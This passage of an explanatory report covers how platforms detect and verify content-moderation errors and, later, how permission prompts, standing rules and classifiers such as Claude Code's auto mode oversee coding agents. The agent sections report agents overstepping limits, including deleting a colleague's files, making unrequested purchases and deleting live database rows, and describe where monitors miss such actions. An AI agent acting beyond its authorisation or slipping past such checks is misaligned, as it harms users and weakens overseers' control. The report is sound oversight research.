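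Three researchers at Meta have proposed a way to use these records despite the selection. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, argue that appeals can't provide an estimate of wrongful removals but can provide a minimum. Each successful appeal is a removal that the platform itself has conceded was wrong. Users who don't appeal can make the count too low, but they can't make it too high. Some reversals may not be real concessions, for example because the platform restored a post as a goodwill gesture. If ε is the share of such reversals, then

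share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals ÷ removals.

Suppose a platform promised that at most 3% of its removals would be wrong, then made one million removals and reversed 47,000. By its own records, its error rate is at least 4.7%. It has broken its promise unless more than 36.2% of those reversals did not correct real errors. A partial count would also show the breach once about 64% of the reversals had arrived.

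The same reasoning puts a minimum on misses without any sampling. If users later report five harmful actions that the monitor in the worked example left unflagged, and reviewers confirm them, its sensitivity is at most 80 ÷ 85, or about 94%. A calculation of a platform's overall catch rate must also include violations removed through every other route, or the upper limit will be too low.

The paper is theoretical and tests no real records, but published figures from TikTok show how hard its conditions can be to meet. ITWeb reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in one quarter and later reinstated 8.36 million, or 4.8%. TikTok would fail a hypothetical 3% limit unless at least 37% of the reinstatements were not genuine.

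That conclusion would be premature. The check requires every reversal to match a removal in the total, but some videos reinstated in a quarter may have been removed in an earlier one. The total might also include videos that TikTok restored in bulk after a software fault. Agarwal and colleagues consider mismatched records the most likely explanation whenever the check indicates a breach, and recommend ruling this out first.

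The appeal reviewer must also judge the same evidence by the same standard as the original decision. If a platform restores posts whenever there is doubt, or accepts new evidence from the user, a reversal doesn't show that the removal was wrong when the platform made it. "Wrong" here means wrong under the platform's own policy. If the software and the appeal reviewers misread a rule in the same way, the error isn't counted.

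Mistaken refusals of appeals may be common, and they also lower the count, but it is still a valid minimum. The European Commission says that out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the closed cases. These disputes are a tiny, self-selected group, so the figure doesn't apply to refused appeals in general.

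A low reversal count is weak evidence that few removals were wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% for removals on Facebook, which implies that about 9% were wrong. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), such figures come from people labelling samples of content the company has acted against. If Facebook reversed 4.8% of removals, as in TikTok's figures, the reversals would account for only about half of those errors. If users could appeal only 2% of removals, reversals could never exceed 2%, so they could not reveal a breach of a 3% limit on wrongful removals.

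Comparing reversals with such an audit can't show that moderation has become worse. If the audit's margin of error includes the true number of wrongful removals, that number is below the margin's upper limit, and the number of genuine reversals is lower still. Reversals can exceed that limit only if the audit or the matching of records is flawed. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare reversals with a target the platform set in advance.

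The Digital Services Act doesn't require such a target. It makes platforms publish indicators of accuracy but lets them define accuracy as the share of removals that nobody overturned. A platform that did so would be measuring accuracy by its own appeal decisions, and could improve its score by granting fewer appeals.

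## Content moderation: user reports, classifiers and reviewers

Appeals reveal some of a platform's wrongful removals. Before a post can be removed, someone or something has to pick it out. On the largest platforms, ordinary users, outside experts and software all do this, and software often removes a post before any person has looked at it. Suppose someone in the EU writes a Facebook post urging readers to attack a local councillor. The post could be removed in four ways.

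### Four routes for one post

A reader can report a Facebook post for breaking the company's rules or send a *notice*, which is a report that the post is illegal. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), a person reviews every notice, first against the company's rules and then, if the post complies, against the law. If several people send notices about the same post, Meta applies its original decision to all of them, so one reviewer's mistake is repeated. Users sent about 654,000 notices in the first half of 2025, and Meta removed or restricted content in response to 19% of them.

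A user whose report doesn't lead to action can ask for a second review. Facebook users made 1.94 million such requests about ordinary posts in those six months, and Meta removed about 190,000 posts as a result. Most of these were presumably violations that a user had found but the initial check had missed, which is a failure of recognition (*v*) rather than reach (*s*).

The notice could also come from a *trusted flagger*, an organisation with expertise in illegal content whose notices platforms must handle with priority. Trusted flaggers sent Facebook 401 notices in the same period, and 79% led to a removal. A technical fault left another 339 that Meta couldn't assign to either Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to any action. Even if all 339 concerned Facebook, 43% of trusted flaggers' notices would have led to a removal, more than twice the rate for ordinary users. Despite the priority,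 Meta acted on their notices only slightly faster, taking a median of 8.4 hours compared with 9.2 hours for notices in general.

If nobody reports a post, a classifier may still flag it for a reviewer. Meta's software orders the review queue by how severe the possible violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. A threat that only a dozen people have read may therefore wait behind a milder post that is going viral.

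Finally, software can remove the post on its own. Matching software looks for copies and near-copies of content that Meta has already ruled a violation, while AI classifiers can act on posts that don't resemble any of that content. People check how the system performs rather than reviewing each post. Before launching a new tool, Meta has it log what it would have removed, and reviewers assess those choices. After launch, engineers track how often users appeal and win, and Meta audits random samples of decisions. Outside these audits, a removed post is reviewed only if its author appeals, so the author selects the cases for verification.

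| Route | Who selects | Who verifies | What goes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| User report | Anyone who sees the post | Usually a reviewer | Violations whose viewers stay silent |
| Trusted flagger's notice | An expert organisation | A reviewer | Anything outside the organisation's subject or capacity |
| Classifier's flag | Software | A reviewer | Posts with low scores or a low place in the queue |
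| Automatic removal | Software | Nobody, unless the author complains or an audit picks the post | Missed violations, and wrongful removals that nobody contests |

The most likely route depends on the kind of violation. In the first half of 2025, software made 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU, but the share was 99% for spam, 94% for nudity, 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. A person would therefore probably make the decision about the councillor.

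Authors filed 2.25 million complaints about removals of ordinary posts, and Meta restored 786,000 posts, equal to 35% of the complaints. The rate was 55% for nudity, where software makes most of the decisions, and 16% for violence and incitement, where people do. This difference is weak evidence that people make fewer mistakes, since the rate was only 27% for spam and 12% for hateful conduct. Authors also choose when to complain, so these rates are a poor guide to how well people and software judge posts in general.

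### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to let anyone notify them of content they consider illegal. A regulator in each member state, the Digital Services Coordinator, decides which organisations become trusted flaggers. When a platform restricts a post, it must give the author its reasons, say whether it used automation, and send a record to a public database. If the author complains, the platform may not decide the complaint using automation alone.

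*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the database with the first reports in the EU's new standard format, which eight platforms published for the second half of 2025. The figures in those reports add up to about 794 million actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, 1.15 million that followed notices from the public, and about 3,500 that followed notices from trusted flaggers. Trusted flaggers are accurate but submit few reports. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) lists only 82 from them in six months.

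The 794 million actions seem to include removals that followed ordinary user reports of rule-breaking as well as machine flags, because Meta's account of its own-initiative removals describes reviewers working through a mixture of both. The public therefore can't tell how many of the posts were found by users. The European Commission says platforms based 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms and conditions, so the legal notice routes matter less than their place in the Act suggests.

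Even the automated share is uncertain for some platforms. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but recorded no decisions in the database as fully automated. X recorded nearly all its decisions as manual, although it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. Snapchat's database entries included 1.76 million actions based on public notices, but its report listed 2,961.

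TikTok's reports and database entries match more closely on automation. Shopifreaks (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. It also reports that the number of TikTok moderators for the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions for the previous half-year. If that rate still held, software would have wrongly removed about 2.3 million items in the first half of 2026.

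The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy indicators by language. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) warned that accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when violations are rare. They recommended reporting precision and *recall* (also called sensitivity). The new format includes accuracy, precision and recall.

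YouTube's figures show why the choice matters. It reported 98.9% accuracy, 86% precision and 0.15% recall for its software on user content. If all three figures describe the same sample, about 1,080 of every 100,000 items were violations, and the software caught fewer than two of them. A system that never flagged anything would also have been 98.9% accurate. But if software took most of the 30 million actions on user content that YouTube initiated itself, a recall of 0.15% would imply billions of violations in half a year, so YouTube probably measured recall in some unusual way.

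Facebook reported recall of 52%, TikTok 94% and X 99%. High figures need the same scrutiny, because a platform that calculates recall only from posts already flagged or reported will overstate it, a problem known as verification bias. Wei and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify the data that platforms must use. They recommend stratified sampling by classifier score, which in their simulations needed far less labelling than simple random sampling.

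Complaints also test reviewers' decisions to leave reported posts up. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the Act's out-of-court dispute bodies, can review potentially violating content that platforms have refused to remove (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 70% of the platforms' decisions to leave reported hate speech online, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The rate ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. The 70% figure covers 1,400 cases (Davies, 2026). People who take a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most. But users had already found these posts and the platforms had declined to remove them, so better selection would not have helped.

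KPMG reviewed the independent audits that the Act requires and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, especially those on complaints, trusted flaggers and misuse of the system. The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions don't comply with the Act, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

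### Meta gives users more of the selection

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would keep using software to search for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting. This moved part of the selection from machines to people. Unlike Gujarat's inspectors, who worked for the regulator, these people are unpaid users who see only the posts they come across.

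Meta said it wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives Meta's estimate that, excluding large spam attacks, one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. The company also switched off some error-prone systems, raised the standard of evidence for others, and sometimes required several layers of review. Because these changes happened together, we can't tell from later results how much of the effect came from relying on users.

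Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told Fortune (2025) that the change to the company's harmful content policies worried him more than the end of fact-checking, which had attracted more attention. Relying on user reports delays enforcement, because nobody can report a post before seeing it. *More Transparency and Less Spin* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2025) warned that enforcement could halt in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. Enforcement continued in the EU, where Facebook's software alone removed 453,000 posts for hateful conduct in the first half of that year.

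Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. But a platform can halve its mistakes by halving its removals, without judging posts any better. Meta did remove less, so its precision, the share of removals that were correct, gives a better idea of how well it judged posts. Precision also rose, though less sharply. The December estimate implies a precision of 80–90%. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the worldwide figure is above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram, and by mid-2026 it was around 91% and 92%, respectively.

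Meta's random samples of viewed content give some idea of whether more violations stayed up. On Facebook, bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter after the announcement, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta acknowledged was partly due to its work to reduce mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta, it had reached 0.20–0.21%, about three times its level before the change. Meta attributes the latest increase to world events, and changes in how reviewers label samples make the 2025 figures hard to compare. The cause of the rise is therefore unclear, but Meta's early description of most problem areas as "largely unchanged" no longer fits violent and graphic content.

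Abuse of politicians seems to have grown much more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate compared comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after Meta's moderation change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. According to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025".

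Both sets of figures could be right. Comments about a few hundred lawmakers are a tiny part of what people view on Facebook, so abuse in those comments could quadruple without affecting the overall rate. Meta also changed its hate speech rules in January 2025, and the digital rights group SMEX argues that, as a result, Meta's later figures probably don't reflect what is on its platforms. A comment that no longer breaks the rules isn't counted in the rate, even if it stays online. On the other hand, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of Meta's policy from that of a more hostile political climate.

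Relying on reports also makes a fall in them hard to interpret. Social Media Today writes that reports of bullying on Facebook in the EU fell by about 30% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and reports of hate speech by about 19%. There may have been less abuse, or users may have stopped bothering to report it.

Meta is giving machines more of the verification work. In early 2025 it began using large language models to remove posts from the review queue when they were very likely to be harmless. By the end of that year, it planned to use newer models across user reports over the next few years, reducing human review where automation is easy and having people concentrate on the most sensitive cases. Meta reported about 7,700 moderators covering the EU in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report. For many less severe violations, users may soon choose which posts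 get checked and software may judge them, the reverse of the usual arrangement in which people confirm machine flags.

### Community Notes

Community Notes divides the work differently and adds context to misleading posts instead of removing them. X developed the system, and Meta began testing its own version in the United States in early 2025, initially based on X's published algorithm. Users can ask for a note through the same menu they use to report a post. Contributors then write notes, other contributors rate them, and a note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

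The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. In simplified form,

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The algorithm fits these values to all the ratings and publishes notes whose estimated helpfulness is high enough. Suppose viewpoints run from −1 to 1, and ignore the baseline and generosity. A partisan note with a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.1 gets 0.6 from a rater at 1 and −0.4 from a rater at −1. A neutral note with a helpfulness of 0.5 gets 0.5 from both. If only people at 1 rated the notes, a simple average would favour the partisan one, but the algorithm attributes most of the partisan note's popularity to shared viewpoint.

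In July 2025, X started a pilot in which AI systems could also write notes, at first only for posts where users had asked for one. People still decided which notes to publish. AI writers can relieve a shortage of notes but not of raters. If contributors supplied 10,000 ratings a day and a note needed 20, at most 500 notes a day could get a decision, however many the AI systems wrote. Raters would also see fewer human-written notes if they spent more of their time on AI notes.

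Requiring agreement protects against one-sided verdicts but leaves some false posts without a note. An accurate note may never appear if one political camp rejects every correction of a popular claim. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, has agreed to advise on whether to expand the system worldwide.

In the EU, Facebook still reduced the spread of posts that fact-checkers had disputed. It did this about 9 million times in the first half of 2025. Software made 78% of these demotions, probably by applying fact-checkers' verdicts to copies of the same claim. Only 4.5% of complaints about the demotions succeeded, compared with 56% of complaints about nudity decisions. Either fact-checkers were usually right or whoever handled the complaints rarely questioned their verdicts.

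### What users and classifiers fail to find

Whether users report a violation depends on how many people see it and who they are. Suppose each viewer independently has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting a threatening post. With 10,000 viewers, a report is almost certain, but with 50 the chance is only about 5%. In a private group where everyone approves of the threat, there may be no chance of a report. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) uses the term "silent bystanders" for people who see violations but don't report them.

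They also describe users who report posts to express political objections, settle personal scores or work together to get someone punished. Careful reviewers only partly correct for this. Suppose reviewers wrongly uphold 5% of reports about harmless posts, whoever wrote the posts. If hostile users report one group's harmless posts ten times as often as another's, that group will suffer ten times as many wrongful removals.

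Changing the reporting form might encourage more people to use it, but there is little evidence on whether it would improve the reports. Shim and Jhaver had 2,936 people in the United States report posts through one of 54 versions of a form. Showing the platform's rules made the process seem more transparent, and a text box made people feel they had more of a say. Participants also wanted to know what happened to their reports and wanted protection against false reports. The experiment measured these impressions but not whether participants identified violations correctly.

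Classifiers don't depend on users' willingness to report, but they do depend on their training examples. If the people who labelled those examples mistook ordinary expressions in a dialect for abuse, a classifier can learn to make the same mistake with anyone who uses that dialect. Research reviewed by Shim and Jhaver found that Black and Indigenous people, LGBTQ+ users and disabled users, among others, face more frequent and more severe moderation. This could result from biased classifiers, hostile reports, or both.

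Performance may also vary by language. On Facebook, Meta later reversed 5.9% of automated actions against ordinary posts in Slovenian, 10.7% in English, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. Reversal rates aren't consistently higher for smaller languages, and some of the differences may arise because speakers of some languages complain more. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven and Pinterest none.

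Classifiers struggle with new kinds of abuse, and matching software can't detect them until someone has identified an example. Bullying is hard to detect even when it isn't new, and Meta says it also needs people to report it because it is so personal. For example, software may miss a photograph of a school gate that frightens the one person who knows why it was sent. That person can report it, but if a threat is posted in a group whose members all approve of it, a classifier may be the only way to find it.

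Random samples could reveal what both methods miss, but Meta and Pinterest sample by views, which gives little weight to small private groups. A platform would have to sample posts or groups as well as views to find out how many threats circulate where nobody reports them.

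## AI agents: rules set in advance and approvals one at a time

An AI agent that deletes a database or publishes a password may do damage that nobody can undo, whereas a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake. Much of the oversight of agents therefore takes place before they act. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write software by editing files and running commands on a user's computer.

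There are three main ways to permit an agent's actions. A person can approve each one, which relies entirely on recognition (*v*). A person can write standing rules in advance, for example that the agent may run tests but never delete files outside the project. Or a classifier, here an AI model that judges each proposed action, can allow or block it without asking anyone. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, found that users often have to choose between approving many actions manually and relying on an automatic reviewer they have little control over.

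Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most subscribers would be placed by default in *auto mode*, in which a classifier decides whether to allow these actions. New sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

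Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure. Fixed rules first allow edits to files inside the project folder and actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. The classifier checks most other actions, starting with a fast filter that gives a one-word answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, the model reconsiders the action with written reasoning. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool output, which might contain an attacker's instructions. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

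The second stage cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

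### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more approval requests. It differs from automation bias because a permission prompt need not contain a verdict for the person to follow. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026) point out that users judge whether each step is safe while trying to finish a task. Routine requests encourage quick, automatic answers, and people find it hard to switch to slow reasoning when an unusual request appears.

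Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts; Anthropic's earlier article reported 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to make a decision. For example, a prompt may show that the agent wants to run a setup script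 but not what the script does.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. In their answers, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may overstate their diligence, so planting a dangerous request and recording whether they approve it gives better evidence.

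### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it did nothing. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

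The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of them stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and reviewers this inattentive would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

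Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline is direct evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the failure, since even fresh testers let through about five in six dangerous commands. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts in their own work. The decline may also partly reflect differences between people, if the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

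The artificial setting probably lowered the human catch rate too, because the testers were not risking their own code. Since each person saw only one dangerous command, the study can't show whether one tester in seven is reliably careful or every tester catches about one dangerous command in seven. If a few people are reliably careful, a company could find them and assign them the reviews.

The comparison also leaves out wrongful refusals. The 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks comes from different data and an earlier version of auto mode than the 89% figure does.

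Still, the gap is large enough that it would remain after considerable correction. In the worked example, someone who approved every action had to recognise 18% of violations to match a person who picked 500 cases to review, and these testers recognised a smaller share than that. The programmer Simon Willison found the case against constant approvals convincing. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) also noted that auto mode would have let through 11% of the commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in material that an agent reads.

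### Harm in sessions already flagged

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

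These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm, and the pipeline flags all six. If it flags 95 manual sessions in total and 250 in auto mode, the harmful shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. The real difference may well reflect fewer harmful actions in auto mode, but Anthropic would need to sample unflagged sessions as well to establish that. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

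### Why users reject more plans than prompts

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more.

Users might reject plans more often than prompts because a plan gives them more to object to. It contains many choices about what to build and how, and a user can reject it over a matter of taste. If users objected to each choice 3% of the time, the rate at which they refuse prompts, and a plan contained 16 independent choices, they would still reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97^16). Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet.

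There is some evidence that developers put real effort into supervising agents at the planning stage. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who concentrate their supervision there. Some have the agent interview them for missing details, and one had a second AI system criticise the plan until both systems agreed on it. Developers at this stage are still deciding what they want, so they can compare the plan with a standard of their own, which someone looking at the 80th shell command of the day often doesn't have.

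Approval rates for plans vary between products, however. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a system called HULA, whose engineers approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated, and warns that reading a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers tend to assume the plan accurately represents the work that follows. A user could therefore greatly improve a plan and still miss a harmful action that never appeared in it. To compare fairly how closely users check plans and single approval prompts, researchers would have to plant equally serious faults in both and count how many users catch.

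### What a permission prompt leaves out

Even an attentive reviewer has no reason to refuse an action that looks harmless on its own. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the approval request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

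In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, those who saw its exact details approved 43.3%, and those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. A fourth group, which saw the same facts organised into a statement of what the action would accomplish, approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but the overall decline suggests that better information helps.

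That information takes time to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 with the statement of consequences. Reviewing the 100,000 actions in the worked example at 33 seconds each would take more than 900 hours. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the reviewer in most products sees only the raw command on a single line.

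These volunteers refused far more unsafe requests than Anthropic's testers did, even with the short description. But half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which would make most people suspicious, and judging requests was their only task.

### Rules that postpone the decision

Standing rules should reduce the reviewer's work, because one decision can cover many actions. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. The day's task required 11 of these actions. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

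One group approved or refused each action. A second group used a classifier that allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five of the day's actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

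| | Approval of every action | Classifier refers actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the classifier arrangement, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

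The rule-writers mostly put off deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. As a result, 199 of their 245 overreach actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The rule-writers did worse than the group that approved actions one at a time because they approved more often when asked. Choosing "ask" doesn't explain the whole result, since the other group also faced a prompt each time. If the rule-writers had refused prompts at that group's rate, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the group did. Some of the difference could be selection, since people who felt strongly about their private messages could write "never" and avoid the prompt. But 31 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for spending, and 19 of those 31 approved the lounge pass. Even if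 the other four would all have refused it, the approval rate would be 54%, against 32% in the other group.

Yan could not identify why they approved more. Perhaps having written rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so they apparently didn't notice the difference.

Good selection is not enough if reviewers accept what they see. The classifier arrangement had a reach of 100% and a precision of 70%, but participants still approved almost half of the overreach. Anthropic's auto mode blocks actions itself instead of asking a reviewer to decide.

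The participants risked no money or data of their own, and they may have wanted some of the extra actions. In every group, at least 84% of those asked approved a call to the airport that the task didn't require. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers after random assignment had ended. The late recruits do not explain the gap, which was 25.0 points among the 94 people from the randomised stage, but only 16 of those people were rule-writers.

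For private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any required action. They couldn't know that when they wrote the rule. A rule about all spending or all deletion applies to useful actions as well as unwanted ones, and "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. Narrower rules, limited to a recipient or an amount, might be easier to commit to.

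### Telling the classifier where the task ends

Rules for a specific task work much better when a classifier applies them. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well, and the checker approves.

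Given the original requests, the three checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that exceeded the user's intended limits. Stronger models did not reliably help. In 132 of 143 such actions, the agent had broken a limit that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier commands, so the checker could not have known about it. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, such as deleting only one user's files in one test environment, the checkers approved between 8% and 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones.

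Stating the limits also helped the agents stay within them. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, no agent proposed an action outside them, so there were no violations for the checkers to catch.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, had earlier tested auto mode on the same kind of deliberately vague task and found that 81.0% of excessive actions got through. This was partly because the classifier did not check 36.8% of the actions that changed something. The agent had made those changes by editing project files, which auto mode allows without a check. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the excessive actions it did check.

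These results are consistent with the 89% in Anthropic's study, which used clearly dangerous commands. In the vague tasks the commands are ordinary, and the harm depends on whose files or which system they affect. The user often knows this and the classifier doesn't, which is a good reason to ask the user for the limits at the start. However, Yang and colleagues took their statements of the limits from the benchmark's answer key and didn't test incomplete or mistaken ones, while real users would leave things out.

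A written limit can also fail if the checker is free to weigh it against other considerations. With the limits stated, Codex rated 30 of the excessive actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk. It approved 16 of those, usually on the grounds that they were small in scale or reversible.

### When sending more to the reviewer lowers safety

If attention wears out, each unnecessary prompt makes the next one less likely to get a proper reading. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with 125 invented agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action on review number *n* is

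*v*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before attention starts to fall.

With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review. The recognition rate then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, a reviewer who receives all 125 actions recognises 48% of the dangerous ones on average, and one who receives only 80 recognises 65% of the dangerous ones in that smaller queue. Sending 80 therefore catches more overall as long as they include at least three quarters of the dangerous actions. The guard lowers *s* (reach) somewhat to keep *v* (recognition) higher.

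Turan's simulation takes account of where each dangerous action falls in the queue:

| Reviews before attention falls (*C*) | Safest share of actions to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best share falls below 100% because of the model's assumptions. Turan chose the curve without fitting it to human data. It assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect and does not recover after a break, and that recognition depends only on the number of reviews, regardless of how many are dangerous. The best share also depends on the guard. If the guard ranked actions no better than chance, reviewing a smaller share would lose more in reach than it gained in recognition.

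The share that Anthropic's testers blocked fell, as the model predicts, but it started at about 17% instead of 100%. Removing prompts can't restore attention that people never gave. In Yan's experiment, participants with the classifier saw ten prompts instead of 18 and still blocked no more overreach, which is consistent with this. But 18 decisions may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is a weak test of the model.

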